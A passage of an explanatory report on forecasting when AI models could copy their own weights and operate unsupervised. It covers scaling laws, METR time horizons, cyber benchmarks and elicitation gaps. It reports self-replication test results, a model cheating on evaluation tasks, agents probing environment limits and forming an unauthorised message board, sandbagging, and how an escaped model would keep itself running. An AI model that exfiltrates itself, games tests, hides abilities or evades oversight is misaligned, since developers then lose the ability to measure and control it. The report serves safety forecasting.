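Because the law adds scale and help together, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6. Half a unit of help then adds 3 to the sum, as much as 1.5 units of C, which is a 32-fold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^20 operations and given this help performs roughly as well as a model trained with 3 × 10^21 would without help. The forecaster fits the law to small models at every hint level, then sets H to zero and C to the size of the planned model.

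The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with the same recipe using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored 2% or less on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict that score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points, and fitting only the three smallest models gave a prediction that was too high. When the scores show no trend, small differences near zero determine the whole curve.

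They also tested families of released models on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For these tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. An ordinary law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The fall in median error mentioned earlier, from 21 percentage points to 4.3, covers both these families and Delphi.

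This is a much longer range than fine-tuning achieved, but there is less evidence for it than the number of forecasts suggests. Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a scaling ladder, and it has only one model at 10^23. The result also depended on training several copies of the smaller models. With one copy at each size, the mean error for logit mixing on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, so the chance differences between training runs described earlier are a practical problem here too.

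A hint is useful for forecasting only if it helps a model that nearly has the skill more than one that doesn't. As a control, the researchers gave the model the right answer with probability H. Scores rose smoothly, but every model that started at zero followed the same line, so the hinted scores added no information for a forecast. Logit mixing also failed to meet this condition on Qwen2.5, where smaller models did better than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models were less confident about the next token, so the teacher's choice replaced theirs more often.

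For dangerous abilities, the floor may be the most serious limitation. The law fitted to all the Delphi models has a floor (F) of 2.5%, so it predicts a 2.5% success rate for any model below the bend, whether the true rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. An error of 3 points is small next to a score of 26%, but it would hide every success rate discussed at the start of this section. Hints are better for predicting when an ability will become common, and repeated sampling is better for measuring it while it is still rare.

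The methods differ widely in reach and in what they require:

| Method | Extrapolates over | Reach | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, repeated sampling | Model size | 2.6 times the compute | An automatic checker, up to 100,000 attempts per problem |
| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | Training loss | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Weights, saved checkpoints, task examples to train on |
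| Jones and colleagues, worst prompts | Number of queries | 10 to 900 times the prompts when forecasting the worst one | Token probabilities or repeated sampling, test prompts like those in real use |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, truncation and masking | Model size | Up to about 20 times the parameters on Qwen2.5 | Correct worked solutions |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, logit mixing | Model size | 1,000 times the compute | Logits, a stronger teacher that divides text into the same tokens |

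### What a version for replication would need

An agent has no written solution to read, so van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of another agent's successful run and letting the model continue from there. The hint level would be the share of the run that the tester replays.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for programming. The researchers wanted to predict which base models, meaning models that have had only their initial training, would make good coding agents after further training. Base models score almost zero on complete tasks because they can rarely operate the tools an agent needs. The researchers therefore took successful runs by frontier models, found the step at which the code first passed its tests, and had each base model take over just before it. Across ten models, the share of tasks a base model solved within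 16 tries had a rank correlation of 0.99 with its fully trained version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. For HumanEval, the test in OpenAI's forecast, the correlation was −0.39.

This is encouraging evidence that partial runs can reveal an agent's potential. But Yu and colleagues ranked existing models and did not predict the score of a larger one. They also tested only the decisive step, after a much stronger model had completed the earlier steps.

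Another option avoids running the agent. Patel and colleagues took measures from the text of experts' solutions and tracked them through a training run. These measures predicted later test scores over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. Records of successful replications could serve as the expert text, though predicting someone else's commands is easier than recovering from one's own mistakes.

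A hinted test of replication would need successful runs to replay. Palisade has some in which Opus 4.6 replicated on weakly defended servers, but human security testers might have to provide runs that get weights out of a well-defended company. The tester would also need to restore several machines to their exact state partway through a run, including any connections the agent had opened. Finally, the test would need a series of models of increasing size, all trained to use tools. Delphi's models haven't been trained this way, so a large developer is better placed to run the test than an outside group.

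Researchers would need to choose the hint carefully, because one that does the difficult part for every model is no better than giving them the answer. The launch script in Fudan's test was in effect a large, fixed hint. As in milestone tests, a replayed run also gives a weak agent a tidier starting point than it would have reached alone, so the fitted law could predict success too early.

The machine time looks manageable. Running each of ten models ten times at each of eleven hint levels takes 1,100 runs per task. At Palisade's 30 to 60 minutes per run, that is three to seven weeks, compared with years for 100,000 unaided attempts.

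None of these papers reports such a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues call safety evaluations a worthwhile next step but did not try any, and Yu and colleagues studied only programming. A developer with its own series of models of increasing size could have run such a test without publishing it.

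## Projecting trends across released models

Few evaluators have their own model ladder. AISI, METR and academic groups mostly test models that companies have released or are about to release, and each company uses its own recipe. Most leading developers have also stopped publishing how much compute they use. Outside forecasters therefore have to fit a curve to a mixed collection of models, usually with the release date or a general capability score on the horizontal axis instead of compute. A general capability score combines a model's results on many tests into a single number.

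A model's release date predicts its abilities only indirectly. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared several ways of forecasting the abilities of agents, suggest that it works as a proxy because developers have used more compute and better algorithms over time. A forecast based on release dates therefore assumes that these trends will continue. If investment collapsed next year, the forecast would be too high, even if the relation between compute and ability stayed the same.

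### Observational scaling laws

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed how to fit a scaling law to public models. They called it an observational scaling law because the forecaster observes existing models instead of training new ones. They started with a table of each model's score on each benchmark, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum, called PC-1, explains around 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, according to Pimpale and colleagues. This means that models that are good at one benchmark are usually good at the others.

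In a simplified version with one component (Ruan and colleagues keep three), the forecast uses two relations:

S = θ log C + ν

score = σ(wS + b)

- S is the general capability score and C is the training compute.
- θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models converts compute into capability, and they differ between families.
- σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section.
- w and b belong to the benchmark and are the same for every family.

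The assumption that w and b are the same for every family makes public models usable. The same compute produces different scores in different families, so the points on a plot of scores against compute are scattered. But if a given capability score predicts the same result whoever trained the model, the forecaster can fit the second relation to all the models at once.

Nobody can forecast a new model family's capabilities from its compute until someone has tested several of its models and estimated θ and ν. A single capability score also leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a dangerous ability may depend on that part. For example, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with one model overall and with another in cyber ability.

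*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar for agents, looking for about 100 cheap test questions whose scores best predict a model's result on an expensive agent benchmark. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, predicting each model's result from the other 13 gave an average error under 4 percentage points, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. This is a fair test for a developer who wants a quick estimate for a new model of ordinary strength. But most of the omitted models lie within the range of the others, so it is a weak test for forecasting self-exfiltration, which concerns a model stronger than any yet tested.

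### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best benchmark score that any model would have reached by a given date. Their six methods start from either compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The others first predict a general capability score, using a straight line, and then convert it into a benchmark score. The capability score is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer.

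To compare the methods, they took 38 models with known results on six benchmarks and sorted them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
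|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute with both indirect methods. This is convenient for outsiders, but the test was easy because some of the periods lasted only two months. An error of 8 points is therefore little guide to how far off a forecast for the following year would be.

For the real forecast, made in February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They chose Elo because nearly every leading model has a rating. The forecast covers three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, with the expert baseline set at 1). SWE-bench Verified and Cybench each have two forecasts, one assuming a simple scaffold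 and the other assuming the best publicly reported scaffolds. The last column shows the best-scaffold dates for these two benchmarks and the date from the only forecast for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best scaffold, January 2026 | Date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
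| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The forecast did well on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for the best scaffolds. That error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, even though the forecast looked much further ahead.

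Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the remaining error. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to take the form that the faulty tests accept. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a curve that levels off at 100%, which accounts for neither effect. A forecaster can predict the score about right and still learn less about ability than the score suggests.

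The RE-Bench forecast can hardly turn out wrong, since its interval covers nearly eight years. On Cybench, the two forecasts differ by only 11 points, compared with 33 on SWE-bench. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench. If more people try, scores will beat the forecast mostly because of that added effort rather than better models. They also warned that progress might be faster than predicted, because almost all their data came from models made before developers began training models to reason at length.

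### Time horizons

Percentage scores on benchmarks stop rising once models solve nearly every task, and a score of 87% doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. Such a curve can take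 the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- t is the time the task takes a human.
- h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.
- k sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Setting P to 0.8 gives h / 4^(1/k), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on k. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.58. With that k, the curve predicts a 91% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 43% chance on an eight-hour task, not much worse than on a five-hour one.

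A 99% horizon would be the relevant measure for a step that must work the first time, such as getting past an alarm. Extending the same curve that far gives about seven seconds, but this figure isn't credible. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks would change the result. Still, the figure shows that a five-hour horizon is little evidence of reliability.

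"Half the time" is also easy to misread as an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group. As with the common-cause problem in the ten-step example, a model with a 50% success rate across tasks may have no chance on the one that matters.

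A horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people timed are new to the task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, not an employee who knows the code.

### From a horizon to a date

METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continues, the horizon after m months is

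h(m) = h(0) × 2^(m/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. A 4-hour horizon grows to about 13 hours in a year with a doubling time of seven months, and to 32 hours with a doubling time of four. After two years the figures are 43 hours and 256 hours, roughly one working week against more than six.

A forecaster can also turn the formula round and ask when the horizon will reach some length H:

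m = D × log2(H / h(0))

Going from a 4-hour horizon to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 5.3 doublings. That is 37 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 21 if it doubles every four. If today's horizon were actually 2 hours instead of 4, the date would be only four to seven months later, which is one doubling time. The forecast therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on today's horizon, and METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed a lot.

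METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models. The last column below shows what a 4-hour horizon would become in a year at each of the new growth rates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | 4-hour horizon after a year |
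|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 28 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 69 hours |

(The 196 days for the new tasks relies on old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. METR rounds 196 days up to seven months.)

The trend in this table gets steeper down each column, as the forecaster ignores older models, and across each row, as METR changes the tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different thing. METR reasonably prefers the new version, but the change of tasks moved a one-year projection from 41 hours to 69, so none of these dates should be read as accurate to the month.

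There is also little data on long tasks. People have been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the others. The post *How to game the METR plot* says that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that decided most of the results in 2025. Since METR had published the topic of each one, a developer could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the original paper's main authors, who believes that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

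In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a fitting procedure that stops the curve from following noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at 89 days per doubling it delays a projected date by about a month, far less than the choice of starting year can shift it.

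### When models outgrow the tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The best models now fail few of METR's tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee adds that this uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

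Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out some ten weeks later. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts nearly 9. Both predictions fall within the uncertainty interval around Opus 4.6's measured horizon, so the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between two trends that differ almost fivefold after a year.

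When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The next large model showed how bad the problem had become. METR (2026) calculated three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its attempts:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
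|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings because of how cheating is scored, which is equivalent to over a year of progress at 89 days per doubling.

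It isn't obvious how a forecast of self-exfiltration should score test runs in which the model cheated. Cheating usually means that the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and that wouldn't help it set up a server. But getting around a test's rules takes some of the same ingenuity as getting around a developer's security.

Because direct measurement has stalled, people have started to estimate horizons from general capability scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on the index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this approach to Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated a horizon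 of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. The rule is Ruan's second relation without an upper limit, and Todd's estimate is well beyond the longest tasks anyone has used to check the rule.

### Cyber ability and the lag of open models

Hacking skill matters more for replication than general software skill, since an agent that can break into a server doesn't need to pay for one. AISI has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. A curve fitted to earlier models would have given little warning of these jumps.

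AISI also makes a simpler forecast that doesn't need a curve. It finds the closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

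For self-replication, this lag may be more useful than a time horizon. An open-weight model has no developer's security to defeat, and a few months from now someone may be able to run one that can do what guarded closed models can do today. A lag of four to seven months would bring the April jump to open models between August and November 2026, but AISI declines to make that prediction because it measured the lag on models that came before the jump. Its simulated networks, like Palisade's servers, also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a perfect forecast of the results would apply only to poorly defended networks.

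### METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

These trends are based almost entirely on publicly released models. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on unreleased models, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Zvi, who blogs about AI, quotes the relevant passages at length.

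Outsiders cannot see part of this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This matters for self-exfiltration because a model may well copy its weights out of a developer's servers before release, and a trend based on release dates would place its abilities months too late.

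METR's own estimate is less precise than the 1.9 figure. It thinks progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

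Naam doubts that AI research assistants explain so much. He argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the speed-up. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because better models should speed up research still further if AI assistance causes the acceleration, whereas a speed-up from catching up would end once the company drew level with its rivals.

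Outsiders can't settle this question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but without that evidence, outsiders have to trust METR on the most important input to any trend forecast.

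### What a change of rate does to a fitted trend

A straight line fitted to several years of data responds very slowly when the rate changes. Suppose a capability score rises by one unit a year for five years and then by two units a year for one year. A least-squares line through all six years has a slope of 1.07, an increase of only 7% when the true rate has doubled. The line still accounts for 99% of the variation in the scores, so the usual measure of fit doesn't reveal the change. A line through only the last two years has a slope of 1.5, which is closer but still too low, and with real data it would rest on only a few models.

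Forecasters can't avoid this trade-off with better statistics. Using a long history makes the estimated rate more precise, but that rate may no longer apply, while an estimate from a short history is more current but can change because of a single unusual model. METR's estimates of 196, 131 and 89 days reflect this trade-off. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* addresses another version of the trade-off by preparing the data in four ways, such as using only models that set a record or only the big companies' main numbered releases.

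These estimates can be combined because METR's baseline period at Anthropic roughly matches the models behind the 89-day doubling time. If that doubling time shortened by a factor of 1.9, in line with the index, it would now be 47 days, and a 4-hour horizon would grow to nearly 900 hours in a year, compared with 13 hours under the old seven-month trend. The calculation is a poor basis for a forecast, because it applies one company's index to an industry-wide trend and assumes that the five-point rule holds far outside METR's tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could only guess that Anthropic's index has more agent and coding tasks than Epoch's. But METR's current tasks can't rule out the 900-hour figure, since they stop being reliable at 16 hours.

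Rates can also fall. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast trend since 2024 will slow once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models, takes up so much of developers' compute that it can no longer grow faster than the total. A change of rate in either direction causes less error in a short projection, such as Anthropic's for small models and GLM-5.2, than in a long one.

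### Whether a software horizon says anything about replication

METR uses time horizons to judge the risk of replication. In late 2025 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and noted that this was on trend. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement for "rogue replication", its term for a model that copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. This reasoning is sound while the horizon is short, since a model that usually fails at a day's well-defined software work is unlikely to run a long criminal enterprise by itself. But it doesn't apply to models with long horizons, and it doesn't establish how long a horizon would be enough for rogue replication.

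Palisade's replication test offers a rough check, because METR has measured the same three models.

| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 1.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Success in Palisade's test | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Both rows rise together, so the horizon carries some information, but it would have made a poor forecast. An S-shaped curve through the first two models, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability score, predicts a success rate of about 30% for Opus 4.6. Even if its true horizon were 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, the curve would predict only about 70%. The horizon little more than doubled between the last two models, but Opus 4.6 completed the final step, at which most of its predecessor's runs had failed. The curve is imprecise anyway because the first two points rest on so few successes, but no general score would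 have shown that a single step was the obstacle.

METR's tasks also differ from replication in the wild. By METR's own account, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Nearly all of this would be reversed for a model trying to replicate, which would face defenders with opposing aims, need scarce money and GPUs, and might fail after one careless login. Witkin thinks the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, which seems too strong given how closely horizons track other measures of ability. Still, these differences suggest that horizons overstate models' ability to replicate.

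It is hard to say how generous the benchmark estimates are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam's figures from inside AI companies also suggest wide variation. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment by Naam in the agents' favour). Estimates from METR's benchmark and the ECI were 41 and 33 times longer. Some of this gap is expected because the companies' researchers know their own work and would finish a task much faster than METR's newcomers. METR estimates this effect at up to about tenfold, which would still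 leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If so, forecasters can't correct benchmark horizons by dividing them all by a constant, because the ratio between benchmark and real-task horizons is changing. Nobody has published a comparable series for replication, with successive generations of models taking the same test against live defenders.

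Persistence fits the idea of a time horizon least of all. An escaped model might have to stay in operation for months, but much of that work would consist of separate short jobs, such as paying a bill, moving to a new server or restarting a failed program. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so months of such work would not count as a months-long task. The model would, however, have to keep getting the jobs right. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each day, it would survive a month 74% of the time and a year less than 3% of the time. Daily reliability, which a 50% horizon barely measures, would determine how long a single copy lasts. A population of copies could tolerate much lower daily reliability, as long as the survivors replaced the copies that failed.

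## How test results can understate what a model can do

A test score records what a model achieved with the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that one group of testers gave it. If the model fails, that shows only that the testers' methods didn't produce a success, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could do with the best available help. Any trend fitted to test scores treats each score as a measure of the model's ability, and so leaves out this gap.

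*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so someone testing a model's French vocabulary may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a dictionary. To prove that a model lacks an ability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including ones nobody has thought of. Even then, someone with access to the weights might get better performance from the model by fine-tuning it.

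### What better elicitation was worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such improvements. They estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score when it can use a search engine, and a model without one would need C′ operations to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain from the search engine is C′/C.

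Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so many of their figures are lower bounds taken from published comparisons. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was at least 20.

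| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
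| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These gains can be converted into time. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of G brings an ability forward by

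log G / log g years

If growth is tenfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 16 months. A forecaster who tested models without the technique would project a date too late by the same amount.

This calculation is rough. The gains apply to particular tasks, as the InstructGPT row shows, and Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Researchers are also less likely to publish techniques that failed, which probably inflates the typical gain. Developers have since made some of these techniques part of ordinary training, most obviously reasoning at length, so the figures don't measure the gap for a 2026 model.

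The gap between a model's test results and what it can do may also grow with scale. Step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, and many of the other techniques for improving performance work only on models that are large enough. A developer who measured the gap on small models and added it to a forecast for a large one could still underestimate what the large model can do.

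The gap still matters after a developer has finished testing. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Some of the techniques they studied cost less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for a model of that size. Many people could afford these techniques, and if the weights are public, the developer can't stop people from using them. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model's measured ability reaches the dangerous level.

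### The computing budget at test time

Several of these techniques work by spending more computation on each task. A test-time computing budget limits that computation, for example by capping how many tokens an agent may write or how many solutions it may try. A scaffold that multiplies the cost of each use by 80 could be too expensive for a product with millions of users, but a tester checking whether the model can do a task at all can usually afford it.

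A replication test should allow as much computation as an escaped model could use, which depends on the model's hardware. A copy on a stolen GPU might have weeks to work on a problem. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's experiment, fifteen television boxes needed a day and a half to set up a new copy, and an 80-fold increase in computation would stretch that to about four months. Better elicitation of this kind would therefore do little to help a model running on household devices.

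Larger reasoning budgets also change what models do during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. It gave agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe the limits of their environment and to join a message board that other agents had improvised without permission. This finding concerns the agents' conduct, not their success at the tasks, but a tester who allowed only a product-sized budget would have seen less of this behavior.

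The surrounding software also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffolding and instructions used in OpenAI's products. Both results are correct for their conditions, but someone who tested only the product setup would have learned very little about what the model does without it.

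### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Testers don't usually know how large the elicitation gap is, because they don't know what the model could have done with perfect help. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the gap themselves. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They measured how much there was to recover by testing the models with the password.

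The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. The result depended mostly on what the testers had to train with:

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good worked answer | Often most of the ability, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of the ability |
| Any number of answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model could do, but often far less than the password revealed |
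| A way to check answers, and a locked model that sometimes succeeded | Most of the ability, on programming and on explaining mistakes |
| A way to check answers, and a locked model that almost never succeeded | Much less, and sometimes nothing |

Fine-tuning on good answers in one area of mathematics also restored ability in others, even when each area had its own password. Training on a subject that wasn't locked was much less effective.

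The result in the third row of the table matters for some real evaluations. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The problem would be worse for a model that could do something no human could demonstrate, because the testers would have no good answers to train it on.

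Without good answers to train the model on, testers have to rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one method that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round has only a 6% chance of including a success. For a replication task of the kind Palisade used, 640 attempts would also take two to four weeks of machine time. So this method is least useful for abilities that a model has but rarely shows, which repeated sampling also struggles to measure.

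These results may still overstate how easily fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, because the locked models followed one simple rule and their training had made the hidden ability especially prominent. In a separate experiment, tiny models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it later. The experiments also tested only whether fine-tuning recovers what a good prompt would have revealed, not what new tools might add.

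Some current models can recognise when they are being tested, and models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score may therefore reflect sandbagging rather than a lack of ability.

### METR's assessment inside AI companies

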